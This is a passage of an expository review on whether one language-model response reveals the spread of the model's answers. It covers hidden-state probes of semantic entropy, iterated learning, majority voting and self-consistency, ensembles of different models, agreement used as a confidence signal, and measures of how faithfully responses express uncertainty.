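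At temperature 1, each move is roughly what a randomly chosen player would do, which fits the crowd reading. But the low-temperature result counts against that reading, because a single run produced the move that won the vote. Lowering the temperature adds no information, so the run must already have computed how the votes were distributed.

At temperature zero, a model picks the most likely token at each step, so for longer answers its output can differ from the winner of a vote over whole answers. Suppose a model starts with "Canberra" 40% of the time and with "Sydney", "It's" and "The" 20% of the time each, and the last two always lead to Sydney. Sydney is then the answer in 60% of samples, but at temperature zero the model outputs Canberra.

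Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the same idea with facts about a fictional world. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, on text by simulated experts who each got a random selection of facts right and the rest wrong. With 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0 and close to 20% at temperature 1.

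By these figures, about 20 of 100 experts agree on the truth about a typical fact and the other 80 are wrong in scattered ways, so the leading answer has a share of about 20% but is right more than 80% of the time. A model that copied this crowd faithfully would be badly underconfident. If the experts shared a misconception, as real people often do, the model would be overconfident instead. So the good calibration of base models on trivia probably doesn't come from matching how many authors hold each view. The tests that measured it put five correctly answered questions in the prompt, and the most natural text to follow them is another correct answer. Predicting that text well means estimating which answer is right, which can differ from the answer most people give.

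Abreu and colleagues also describe two ways besides voting that a model can outperform the experts. Lawyers write more about law than other people do, so a model can learn to give them more weight on legal questions. A model can also combine facts known to different experts. Suppose one author knows only which city a company has its headquarters in, and another knows only who is mayor of that city. Neither could name the mayor of the company's home city, but a model that learned from both could, and its response would not represent any single author's knowledge.

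### Does a chain of thought work like Min-k?

In Mozer and colleagues' Min-k model, people answer from a couple of remembered examples. A long chain of thought could work similarly if the considerations that happen to come up first decide the answer.

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) looks for tokens in a response where a different choice could lead to a different answer. The method goes through one response token by token and, at each point, samples new continuations from the likely alternatives. GPT-3.5's responses contained such tokens. By the time the model wrote the answer, the answer's tokens had a probability close to 100%, so measuring uncertainty only there would suggest that the model had hardly any.

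Chain-of-thought reasoning does resemble Min-k in one respect. Once the reasoning has taken a certain turn, the model continues as if the answer were settled, and the final probabilities no longer reflect the alternatives that other runs would have reached. This is consistent with the poor calibration of base models that reason before answering, which Nakkiran and colleagues attribute to the model's inability to predict its answer before doing the work.

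Language models differ from people in the Min-k model in two important ways, though. A person in the Min-k model has the same two memories for every question, while a language model can bring up different considerations each time. A run can also contain information about how well its own reasoning is going, which Min-k leaves out. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests this on a model that passes text through the same layers several times. The author trained a simple classifier on the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes at every token. After 48 tokens of reasoning, in responses that had not yet stated an answer, the classifier ranked a response that would turn out right above one that would turn out wrong 76% of the time. Simple features of the visible text gave 52%, close to chance.

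Only 45 of the 412 responses in that test were wrong, so the figures are rough. Another reader of the visible text did about as well as the hidden states when comparing responses to different questions, but some signal remained between two responses to the same question. Both responses come from the same answer distribution, so that signal must concern the particular chain of thought. Neither the individual view nor the crowd view includes this kind of knowledge.

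### What a run contains about other runs

All runs on the same prompt perform the same computation, apart from rounding, until the software samples the first token. The students who predicted lifespans in 2006 came with different memories, but runs have no memories of their own, so they all contain the same information at the end of the question.

That leaves the problem of the Galton board, whether this shared state says anything about where the runs will end up. The add-ons that Nakkiran and colleagues trained to predict a model's answers suggest that for short answers it does. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, looked for the information directly. They sampled ten responses to each question at temperature 1, sorted them into semantic classes, and measured their spread as

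H = −Σ p × ln p,

where p is the share of each class. Unanimous samples have a semantic entropy of zero, a 70/20/10 split has 0.80, and ten different answers have 2.30. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the hidden state at one token of one response, to say whether the entropy was high or low.

Given one question with high entropy and one with low, the probes ranked them correctly between 70% and 95% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. They did nearly as well when applied to the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

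A probe can succeed just by recognising the type of question. One set of medical questions included many that called for yes or no, which leave little room for variety, and the probe for a weak model seems to have done well there by recognising them. Kossen and colleagues therefore also gave one model a passage containing the information needed for each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and the average entropy of its samples fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although its training had included no such passages. They would not have fallen if the probe only recognised obscure topics, because the topics were the same.

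*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to both ends of the response, using four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families. At the end of the question, probes predicted Σp², the chance that two samples would agree. They ranked pairs of questions correctly by this measure 75% to 78% of the time on school maths, and 63% to 74% of the time on questions about social bias and safety.

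Yu and colleagues also trained probes on the hidden state after an answer, to rank the possible answers to a question by how often the model gives them. Some of these probes were trained only on pairs of wrong answers, yet on two question sets they picked out right answers better than a baseline that used the probability of the text. A probe trained to recognise right answers, on pairs in which the wrong answer was more common, did worse than the baseline. Probes that seem to detect truth may therefore be detecting how often the model would give an answer. These results are good evidence for the individual reading, since a run that has just given a rare answer contains a sign that the answer is rare. But a probe that detects frequency would rate a misconception that the model gives 95% of the time as highly as a fact.

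Even before a model begins a long answer, its hidden states contain some information about whether the answer will be correct. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe on the last prompt token ranked programming tasks that the model would solve at the first attempt above tasks it would fail in 88% of comparisons. Ranking by prompt length alone was right in 66%. Much of the difference could come from the difficulty of the task, which a good programmer might also judge from the question.

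All these probes recover one number or an ordering, not a full list of answers with their probabilities. They show that a trained classifier can find this information, but not whether the model uses it. The evidence supports a modest version of the individual reading, in which a run usually contains a rough measure of how much other runs would vary.

### Iterated learning without a memory

Lewandowsky and colleagues tested whether individuals know a distribution by using each person's answer to form their next question. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, did the same with GPT-4, with a new call for each question. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds at temperature 1 on the same six everyday quantities as the human study.

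The answers stopped depending on the starting point after about two rounds for lifespans and eleven for film earnings. The most common values matched those from people, although Zhu and Griffiths had only published graphs of the human answers to work from and compared them by eye. The clearest difference was in the pharaohs' reigns, which people overestimate and GPT-4 estimated more accurately.

The method assumes that the model draws each answer from a Bayesian posterior. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) shows what can happen if it doesn't. In Zhu and Griffiths' coin task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten tosses and predicted the number of heads in 100 more, and its prediction set the coin's bias for the next round. The chains drifted towards all heads or all tails, as if the model believed that nearly every coin was completely biased.

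A model with no such belief could produce the same result by repeating the proportion it sees. After 7 heads in 10 tosses it predicts 70 in 100, and the next ten tosses come from a coin with a 70% chance of heads. The count wanders until it happens to reach 0 or 10, and then it can never change again. A chain that starts at 7 ends at all heads 70% of the time. Cui and Yu therefore varied the starting point, because chains of posterior draws should forget it. They tested six models:

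| Model | Where the coin chains ended |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | At all heads or all tails, in proportions set by the start |
| GPT-4o | At all heads, because it avoided predicting zero heads |
| Gemma 2 2B | Mostly at all tails, because it avoided predicting all heads |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Around a fair coin, whatever the start |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Towards few heads, whatever the start |

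On lifespans, each of the six models ended up with similar distributions from every starting point, which Cui and Yu take as evidence that the models were sampling. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the random ages add variation of their own. A model that always gave the median lifespan for the stated age would do the same, though its answers would be more tightly bunched.

A bigger problem is that a model has no memory between calls. Under Min-k, a person's chain gets stuck on one answer because the person has the same few memories in every round. Suppose instead that each call resembles a new person, who recalls one man who outlived the stated age and reports how long he lived. That chain never gets stuck, and it converges on a distribution that weights each lifespan by its length. If real lifespans average 75 years with a standard deviation of 16, the chain's answers average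 75 + 16²/75, or about 78, a difference that someone comparing graphs by eye would probably miss.

A queue of people who each know of one death would therefore pass the test. In the human study, the whole chain came from one person's memory, so it could show that the person had more than two examples. A chain of separate calls can show roughly what background knowledge the model's answers draw on, but it can't show that any one call contains more than the example it returns. Running every round in one conversation wouldn't fix this, because the earlier answers would be in the prompt and could influence the later ones.

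Asking one run for the whole distribution is more direct. GPT-4o could describe a 70/30 split that it failed to sample from, so a single run can contain information about a distribution that the model's samples don't show, at least when the prompt supplies that distribution.

Better answers from pooled samples don't show whether a model is an individual or a crowd either, because pooling helps with guesses from one person as well as guesses from many. Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, asked ten models how many marbles, sweets or coins would fit in various containers. For every model, the median of 30 samples was closer to the truth than its single answer at temperature zero, though only barely for GPT-4. They accept that one model is not a true crowd, and compare the samples to repeated guesses by one person.

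### From the run to the response

The comparison to a crowd works least well for errors. Members of a useful crowd make different mistakes, but runs of one model share the same weights and so tend to make the same mistakes. Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot whose training data ends before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and which still names France as champions. Asking it again adds no information about the final. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from a small post-trained model, Gemma 3 4B. All ten answers were right on 48% of the questions and wrong on 36%. A crowd of 4,000 people with different educations would rarely be so uniformly right or wrong.

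A single response, though, may not show how likely it is to be right, even when the run that produced it contains information about that. Cacioli also asked the same model for an answer and a confidence percentage on 1,000 other trivia questions. It was right on 57% of them but gave close to the maximum confidence on 98%. Its stated confidence could be used to tell a right response from a wrong one with 55% accuracy. Probes on the hidden states of the same runs reached 62% to 84%, depending on the layer and token. Much of the information about correctness was therefore in the run but not in the text. Fine-tuning brought some of it into the stated confidence, so its absence from an ordinary response doesn't mean that the model lacked it.

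## What majority votes and ensembles add

A run often contains information about its own reliability that the response leaves out. Anyone who can query the model again can get some of it by sampling several responses and combining them. The combined answer may be much better than a single response, no better, or even worse, depending on the kind of mistakes the model makes.

### Two ways to combine answers

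Self-consistency, which researchers at Google introduced in 2022, is a vote among samples from one model:

1. Send the same prompt several times at a temperature above zero, and let the model reason before each answer.
2. Discard the reasoning and keep the final answers.
3. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
4. Return the answer with the most samples.

The procedure people usually call a majority vote picks the answer with the most votes, even if that is not more than half. It doesn't check whether any answer is right.

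Numerical estimates seldom match exactly, so taking their mean or median makes more sense than voting. Voting and averaging also work with an ensemble of different models. Samples from one model form an inner crowd, like repeated guesses from one person, and different models form an outer crowd.

### What a vote can remove

Suppose the question has a yes or no answer, and each sample is right with the same probability. A majority vote is then right this often:

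| Samples | Each sample right 60% of the time | Each sample right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

With enough samples, a majority vote returns the model's most probable answer. This removes the randomness of drawing a single response, but it also makes the vote favor that answer more strongly than the model does, whether the answer is right or wrong.

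The effect on accuracy over many questions depends on how often the model leans the right way. Suppose a model's samples are right 60% of the time on 80 questions and 40% of the time on another 20. One sample per question gets 56 right on average, and a large vote gets 80. Another model is always right on 50 questions and right 40% of the time on the other 50. One sample per question gets 70 right, but a large vote gets only 50. (A calibrated model can't lose accuracy this way.)

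Voting works better when wrong answers differ. If a model gives the right number 40% of the time and each of twelve wrong numbers 5% of the time, a vote of 25 samples will almost always pick the right one. On a yes/no question, the 60% of samples that are wrong would all give the same answer, and the vote would be right only about 15% of the time.

### What an average can remove

For a numerical estimate, we can split the error into two parts:

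estimate = truth + error shared by all of the model's samples + error that varies between samples.

A model that imagines sweets as smaller than they are will overestimate how many fit in a jar in every sample, and each sample will also be somewhat higher or lower by chance. Suppose that over many questions both parts average zero and have a variance of 9, and that different models' errors are independent:

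| Estimate | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| One sample | 9 + 9 = 18 |
| Average of three samples from one model | 9 + 9/3 = 12 |
| Average of unlimited samples from one model | 9 |
| Average of one sample from each of two models | 18/2 = 9 |
| Average of unlimited samples from each of two models | 9/2 = 4.5 |

One sample from a second model helps as much here as any number of further samples from the first. The advantage shrinks if the models tend to make the same mistakes. If the shared parts of their errors have a correlation of 0.5, one sample from each of two models gives an expected squared error of 11.25, and even an unlimited number of such models would leave an error of 4.5.

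The spread of one model's samples measures only the part of the error that varies between samples. The average of 100 samples from the model in the table has a typical error of about 3, because all 100 share the other part of the error. Someone who sees that the samples have a standard deviation of about 3 might wrongly conclude that their average is accurate to within about 0.3. The casino visitors' repeated guesses were misleading in the same way.

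In *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014), Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues worked out a general theory for groups of people. They call a crowd wise if a weighted average of its members' judgments has a smaller expected squared error than a randomly chosen member's judgment. The best crowd has members whose judgments are as negatively correlated as possible, so that one tends to be too high when another is too low. A less skilled judge can therefore be a better addition than a more skilled one who errs the same way as everyone else. They also found that combining judgments is almost always better than trying to pick the best member, unless someone can identify that member with certainty.

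### Yes/no questions that are hard to check

Voting added little in an experiment on questions whose answers could not be checked automatically. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested five open-weight models, with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, on yes/no or true/false questions. They used 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) and 100 each from BoolQ (facts), Com2Sense (common sense) and a new set of forecasting questions about events after the models' training data ended.

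For every question, they drew 25 samples from each model at temperature 0.7 and another 25 at temperature 1. They combined the samples by five rules:

- a majority vote;
- the answer with the highest stated confidence;
- a vote weighted by stated confidence;
- a vote weighted by how popular the model predicted each answer would be;
- the "surprisingly popular" rule, which picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted.

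The last rule comes from research on people. Suppose 80% of people wrongly answer "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and people predict on average that 92% will say "yes". "No" gets 20% of the votes, more than the 8% people expected, so the rule correctly picks "no". It works because people who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect many others to get it wrong.

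These are the percentages of right answers at temperature 1, for one sample on average and then for a majority of 25:

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam | BoolQ | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27, 29 | 61, 61 | 53, 54 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 10, 12 | 74, 80 | 50, 49 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 12, 9 | 80, 80 | 49, 45 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28, 25 | 75, 77 | 50, 50 |
| Qwen3-235B | 21, 20 | 70, 70 | 52, 52 |

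The other rules were no more reliable. On BoolQ, weighting votes by predicted popularity raised Gemma's accuracy to 70% but lowered GPT-oss-20B's to 67%. Pooling the votes of all five models, 125 per question, did not consistently help either.

The Com2Sense results probably contain a processing error. For three of the four models reported, majority voting was 23 to 24 percentage points less accurate than a single sample. For GPT-oss-120B, accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. This drop is possible only if the right answer averaged at least ten of the 25 votes on the questions the majority got wrong. The winner of such close votes should often change from one batch of samples to the next, but on this dataset it changed between the two temperatures in only 1.5% of cases.

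The other question sets explain much of the failure. Humanity's Last Exam excluded questions that leading models could answer, so models tend to get its yes/no questions wrong, and voting strengthens that tendency. On the forecasts, the models were right about half the time, so voting had no useful tendency to strengthen. BoolQ is the fairest test of voting on questions a model partly knows. There, one model gained six points, another gained two and three gained nothing, but with only 100 questions the margin of error is about eight to ten points.

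### How similar the models' mistakes are

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues blame correlated errors, both among samples from one model and between models from different families.

They report that the winning answer differed between the two temperatures in only 2.9% of cases, and they take this as evidence that resampling adds little variety. But this doesn't show that individual samples rarely differ, because voting can produce a stable winner even when the samples vary a lot. If every question had a 70/30 split, two batches of 25 samples would have different winners only about 3% of the time.

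They also tested whether models agree when there is nothing to know. They generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told models to choose A, B, C or D after each one. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The chance level accounts for how often each model picks each letter, so kappa would not rise just because two models both pick B often. Some pairs of models reached a kappa of about 0.35. If both models in such a pair picked all four letters equally often, they would make the same choice 51% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

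Two models can therefore agree without sharing any relevant knowledge. The experiment doesn't show how much of their agreement on real questions has the same cause, since relevant knowledge can also influence their answers to those questions.

### Voting in mathematics

A verifier is anything that checks answers reliably, such as a program that runs code against tests. With a verifier, only one of many samples needs to be right. If each sample has a 10% chance of being right, there is a 93% chance that at least one of 25 is, and the verifier will find it.

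Self-consistency chooses an answer by vote, without a verifier. Researchers need an answer key only to measure how accurate the vote was. This counts against the argument by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues that voting succeeds in mathematics because verifiers filter out wrong answers, and not because agreement is a sign of truth.

Their own data on mathematics also count against the claim. They drew 200 samples for each of 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The most common answer was right on 74% to 96% of the problems, depending on the model. On harder problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the range was 24% to 96%, so the weakest model's most common answer was usually wrong.

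Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, made a more direct comparison. They sampled GPT-OSS-20B five times on each problem from AIME 2025 and tried several ways to choose one of the five answers:

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 76.3% |
| By a reward model (three tested) | 79.8% to 80.0% |
| By a language model acting as judge (two methods) | 81.3% to 82.9% |
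| By majority vote | 85.4% |
| By perfect knowledge of the right answer | 91.0% |

A reward model is trained to score responses, so it acts as an imperfect verifier. Voting, which needs no verifier, beat all three reward models, though its lead over the better judging method was within the margin of error. A perfect verifier would have added almost six more points.

The same model, GPT-OSS-20B, gained nothing from voting on Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' yes/no forecasts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so different mistakes usually lead to different wrong answers, while sound chains of thought all lead to the same right one. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so wrong responses all agree. In this respect yes/no questions are the least favourable setting for voting, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues consider them the most favourable.

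Samples and models can also make the same mistakes in mathematics, and drawing more samples would not correct them. On the MATH problems where the vote was wrong, the most common wrong answer made up 65% to 87% of the wrong responses. When several models got a MATH problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

Komiyama and colleagues study majority voting as the number of samples grows without limit. The vote then becomes certain to return the model's most probable answer, and GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on AIME 2025 levels off at 90%. To approach this limit with fewer samples, their method keeps sampling until there is strong enough evidence that the leading answer would stay ahead. It might stop after three answers if they all agree, but it continues if they differ. On a set of 500 MATH problems, the method matched the accuracy of a fixed ten samples with an average of about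 three, and that of a fixed 100 with about ten. It tests only which answer the model is most likely to give, so it stops just as quickly on a mistake that the model always makes.

### Averaging numerical estimates

Studies report gains more consistently from averaging numerical estimates than from voting on yes-or-no answers. Estimates of 80 and 120 average to 100, but "yes" and "no" have no midpoint. An average can also improve just by getting closer to the truth, whereas a vote has to change from wrong to right.

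Some of the gain is guaranteed, however, because the absolute error of an average can never be larger than the average absolute error of the estimates in it. If all the estimates are too low, the two are equal, and if some are too low and others too high, the errors partly cancel out. Evidence of a wise crowd therefore depends on how much better the average did than a typical estimate, not just on whether it did better.

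Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight questions, 30 times each. Gemini's estimates of how many units of blood people donate each day were off by 17% on average, but their mean was off by only 1%. Claude's estimates of an unnamed company's share price were off by 22.55% on average, and their mean was off by the same amount. These two errors are equal only when all the estimates err in the same direction, so more samples of the same kind would not have helped.

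The choice between mean, median and most common answer matters too. Chuang and colleagues compared them on their questions about filling containers. An error of 1 in this table means that the estimate was off by 100% of the true number:

| Who answered | Median | Most common answer | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.49 | 1.07 | 3.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1,588 |
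| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.29 |

A few extreme estimates can distort a mean but barely move a median. The most common answer did worse than the median because it doesn't depend on how close the other estimates are to each other. If a model answers 50, 50, 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110, the most common answer is 50, although most of the samples are near 100.

Taking the median of the samples does not remove the error they all share. In the same study, models predicted Kamala Harris's share of the vote in each US state in 2024. The median gave the best forecast of the methods tested, but it was still biased towards the Democrats.

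### Whether different models are worth more

In *Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, 2026), three older models estimated people's weights, objects' weights and product prices from photographs. The researchers took the median of one answer from each model at temperature 0. This median was, on average, more accurate than 68% of individual estimates. The baseline for comparison is 50%, because a median is more accurate than about half of the estimates it summarises even if they all err in the same direction.

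Sampling each model 15 times at each of five temperatures gave no significant further improvement on the two weight-estimation datasets. In one example, two models underestimated a person's weight and the third overestimated it. Resampling any one of them would have kept its bias. New information can help more than combining answers from several models or repeated samples from one. Telling the models a product's title cut the average error of their median price estimate from 88% to 45%.

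Brenne and Meske's results for mixed crowds are less clear. They averaged ten new estimates from each of their three models and compared this with the average of 30 estimates from one model. The mixed average was the most accurate on three of the eight questions and the least accurate on one. Including weaker models can make the average less accurate. For the cost of rebuilding New York's subway, Claude's average was off by 41%, Gemini's by 403%, and the mixed average by 72%. Anyone who knew that Claude was best on this question would have done better to use its estimates alone.

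A vote can also combine answers from different models. Komiyama and colleagues combined GPT-OSS-20B, whose limit on AIME 2025 was 90%, with a weaker model whose limit was 73%, and the combination reached 93.3%. The gain was one problem out of 30, and they chose the models' weights using the right answers. In a fairer test, they set the weights on the 2024 exam and applied them to the 2025 exam, where 64% of 165 three-model combinations did at least as well as their best member.

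### Forecasting and the choice of members

Forecasting is a hard test for ensembles because models can't have read about outcomes that came after their training data. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, had 15 models estimate the probability of events from a prediction market. On the 94 questions resolved after all the models' training data ended, the plain average of their estimates had a Brier score of 0.313. Lower is better, so this was worse than answering 50% to every question, which would have scored 0.25.

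Douven then used 160 earlier questions to learn a weight for each model, which lowered the score on the 94 later questions to 0.241. The weights correlated more strongly with how much a model's errors differed from the others' (0.48) than with its accuracy (−0.08). This fits Davis-Stober and colleagues' point about members who err differently. Their theory allows only positive weights, though, and nine of Douven's 15 were negative, so a high estimate from one of those nine models lowered the combined estimate.

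The improvement over always answering 50% is small, and part of the improvement over the plain average probably comes from avoiding extreme probabilities. Douven found that a formula based on the difference between just two models' estimates scored 0.243, even though it can only give probabilities between 27% and 73%. But the learned weights did capture some information, since they ranked an event that happened above one that didn't 63% of the time. The plain average did so 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

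A large ensemble may contain little more information than a small one. In *Diverse by Reasoning*, Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues (2026) sorted 25 models into three groups by how similar their written reasoning was, and picked the most typical model from each. On 100 yes/no forecasts, the vote of these three models was right 81 times and the vote of all 25 was right 80 times. On a second set, which gives partial credit, the three models scored 0.302 and all 25 scored 0.296.

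These differences are too small to show that the three models were better, but the three matched the full ensemble with 88% fewer queries. Picking models that were as different as possible did not work as well. On the second set, such a group did worse than about 95% of random groups of the same size. Models can differ because some of them are inaccurate, so difference is useful only when the members are also reasonably accurate.

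Models can also discuss a question before they answer. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) put small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in groups of three and had them exchange short messages until they agreed. When the models estimated how many plastic disks were in a jar, the agreed answers had a mean squared error of 0.164 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.195 for the average of the same models' initial answers. Discussion also helped them predict reviewers' decisions on research papers and results at the 2026 football World Cup. When the group was three copies of the same model, discussing the disks or the papers did not significantly improve accuracy.

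But the best single model beat the mixed group on all three tasks. Google's model was best on the disk and football tasks, and Anthropic's was best on the papers task. The practical reason to use a mixed group is that nobody knew beforehand which model to trust.

### Agreement as a sign of confidence

Developers use agreement among samples to decide which answers to accept automatically and which to send to a person or another model. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, audited this practice with 265,000 samples that 53 people collected for a graduate course. Each time they gave a question to a model from the GPT-4.1 family, they drew 50 samples. The questions came from AIME and from GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

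Agreement went with accuracy in every comparison, but weakly. The rank correlation between an answer's share of the samples and whether it was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. It was weakest for the largest model, GPT-4.1, on GPQA:

| Model on GPQA | Results with at least 80% agreement | Share of those that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with chain of thought | 59% | 28% |
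| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other more than mini's did but were no more accurate. A rule that accepted any answer with 80% agreement would have accepted most of GPT-4.1's answers, and nearly half of those were wrong. Many of these mistakes persisted across prompts written by different people. On 28% of the questions, everyone who asked GPT-4.1 got a wrong answer with high agreement. A few of the questions may have had wrong answer keys.

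Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions and sampled again. GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same in all three orders for only 56% of the questions, and mini's for 35%. Fifty samples with the options in one order can agree on an answer that would change if the options were rearranged, so detecting this instability requires changing the prompt.

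The main audit covers an older model family without reasoning training. A smaller test of newer Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions, found a similar pattern. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20% of the time and the larger Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36% of the time.

Agreement between models from different companies is better evidence only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. If instead both are wrong on 20% of the questions, and they choose the same wrong option in 70% of those cases, an answer they agree on is right only 81% of the time.

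Ding's results are closer to the second case. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions (71%), compared with the 38% expected if their choices were unrelated. The figure was 10 of 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6 of 12 for Opus, though the Opus result could be chance with so few questions.

Agreement is more dependable for deciding how many samples to draw. In Ding's simulations, stopping early when the samples agreed reduced the number of samples by 60% without increasing mistakes. Almost all the skipped samples would have repeated the same answer, right or wrong.

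### From a vote to one answer

If 20 of 25 samples give answer A, the model's sampling confidence in A is probably between about 61% and 91%. Estimating how likely A is to be right requires the model's record on similar questions. When at least 80% of samples agreed on a GPQA question, GPT-4.1 was right 52% of the time, and mini with a chain of thought was right 72% of the time.

A majority vote's accuracy doesn't apply to each sample in it. If every sample is right 60% of the time, a vote of 25 is right 85% of the time, but a user who receives one sample still has a 60% chance of a right answer. If the user also learns that the vote chose the same answer, the vote's accuracy applies. Otherwise, the response could be one that the vote would have rejected. On AIME 2025, a vote of five was right 85.4% of the time, compared with 76.3% for one response.

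With numerical estimates, an ensemble can even be right every time when all of its members are always wrong. Suppose one model always overestimates people's weight by 20 kg and another always underestimates it by 20 kg. Their average is exact for every person, but either model's answer alone is off by 20 kg.

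## Whether a single answer can report the model's uncertainty

The third premise is that one response shows how common its answer is among the model's samples. This premise fails in the opening example, where all 100 responses state their answers as plain fact. Researchers have measured how far real responses fall short of it and have tried to make it true by prompting and training models. Training has helped more than prompting, but it mostly teaches models to report how likely an answer is to be right rather than how common it is among their samples.

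### Measuring faithfulness

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed the measure that most later work uses. They split a response into separate claims, or assertions, and compare two numbers for each assertion A:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |dec(A) − conf(A)|

Here n is the number of assertions. The decisiveness, dec(A), is the probability a reader would assign to A from the response alone. The confidence, conf(A), is the share of answers that don't contradict A when the model is asked the same question 20 more times. Both numbers run from 0 to 1, and a response scores 1 if dec(A) equals conf(A) for every assertion.

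Suppose half of a model's samples give 1961 as a politician's birth year and the rest give other years. The response "He was born in 1961" has a decisiveness of about 1 and a confidence of 0.5, so its faithfulness is 1 − |1 − 0.5| = 0.5. "I think it was 1961, but I'm not sure" might have a decisiveness of 0.5, which would give it a perfect score. Needless hedging lowers the score by the same amount. If every sample gave 1961, the hedged response would score 0.5 and the plain one 1.

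Padding a response with safe claims can raise its score. If the first response also states that the man is a politician, and every sample agrees, the average gap halves and the response scores 0.75, though its claim about the birth year is as misleading as before. Vague answers also score well, since "the 1960s" contradicts neither 1961 nor 1964.

Yona and her co-authors tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two sets of factual questions. PopQA includes many questions about obscure people and things, and Natural Questions is drawn from questions people typed into a search engine. They used Gemini Ultra to rate decisiveness and detect contradictions.

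A plain average would flatter a model that seldom varies its answers. If its average confidence is 90% and it always sounds certain, it scores 0.9 without ever expressing doubt. They therefore sorted the responses into ten bins by confidence and gave every bin equal weight, so that always sounding certain scores about 0.5. These are the results for the two strongest models:

| Prompt | Gemini Ultra, PopQA | GPT-4, PopQA | Gemini Ultra, Natural Questions | GPT-4, Natural Questions |
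|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Be less specific if unsure | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Hedge if unsure | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Hedge if unsure, with four examples | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

With the first prompt, none of the five models expressed any uncertainty. When told to hedge, the models sometimes did, but often in the wrong places. Adding examples helped GPT-4 on PopQA but eliminated Gemini Ultra's gain.

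All of these responses were generated at temperature 0, which usually gives the model's most common answer. We can therefore infer little from these results about a user who receives a rare one. In the 70/20/10 example, stating A without hedging scores 0.7, while stating C the same way scores 0.1.

### Later models and a problem with the baseline

A year later, Liu, Yona and colleagues (*MetaFaith*, 2025) ran a much larger test, with 16 models and ten question sets on subjects from trivia to mathematics. When the models were not asked to express uncertainty, their average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of several simple requests for each model and question set, the averages ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. The exact wording of the request made little difference.

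Their own method uses a second language model to write a system instruction, which stays in place before the user's question. The most successful version describes the model as very good at judging its own certainty and gives examples of hedging phrases. On PopQA, it raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 0.60 to about 0.73. With hedging phrases alone, GPT-4o mini reached about 0.69, so describing the model as a good judge of its certainty accounts for the smaller part of the gain. Excluding ties, human judges preferred the resulting responses to those from a simple request 83% of the time.

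*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that current leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7, and describes 0.5 as the score of a strategy whose decisiveness is independent of confidence. That is true of a model that always sounds certain, but a model that words every answer as a coin toss can score higher. Its decisiveness is always 0.5, so if its confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average gap between the two is 0.25 and the score is 0.75.

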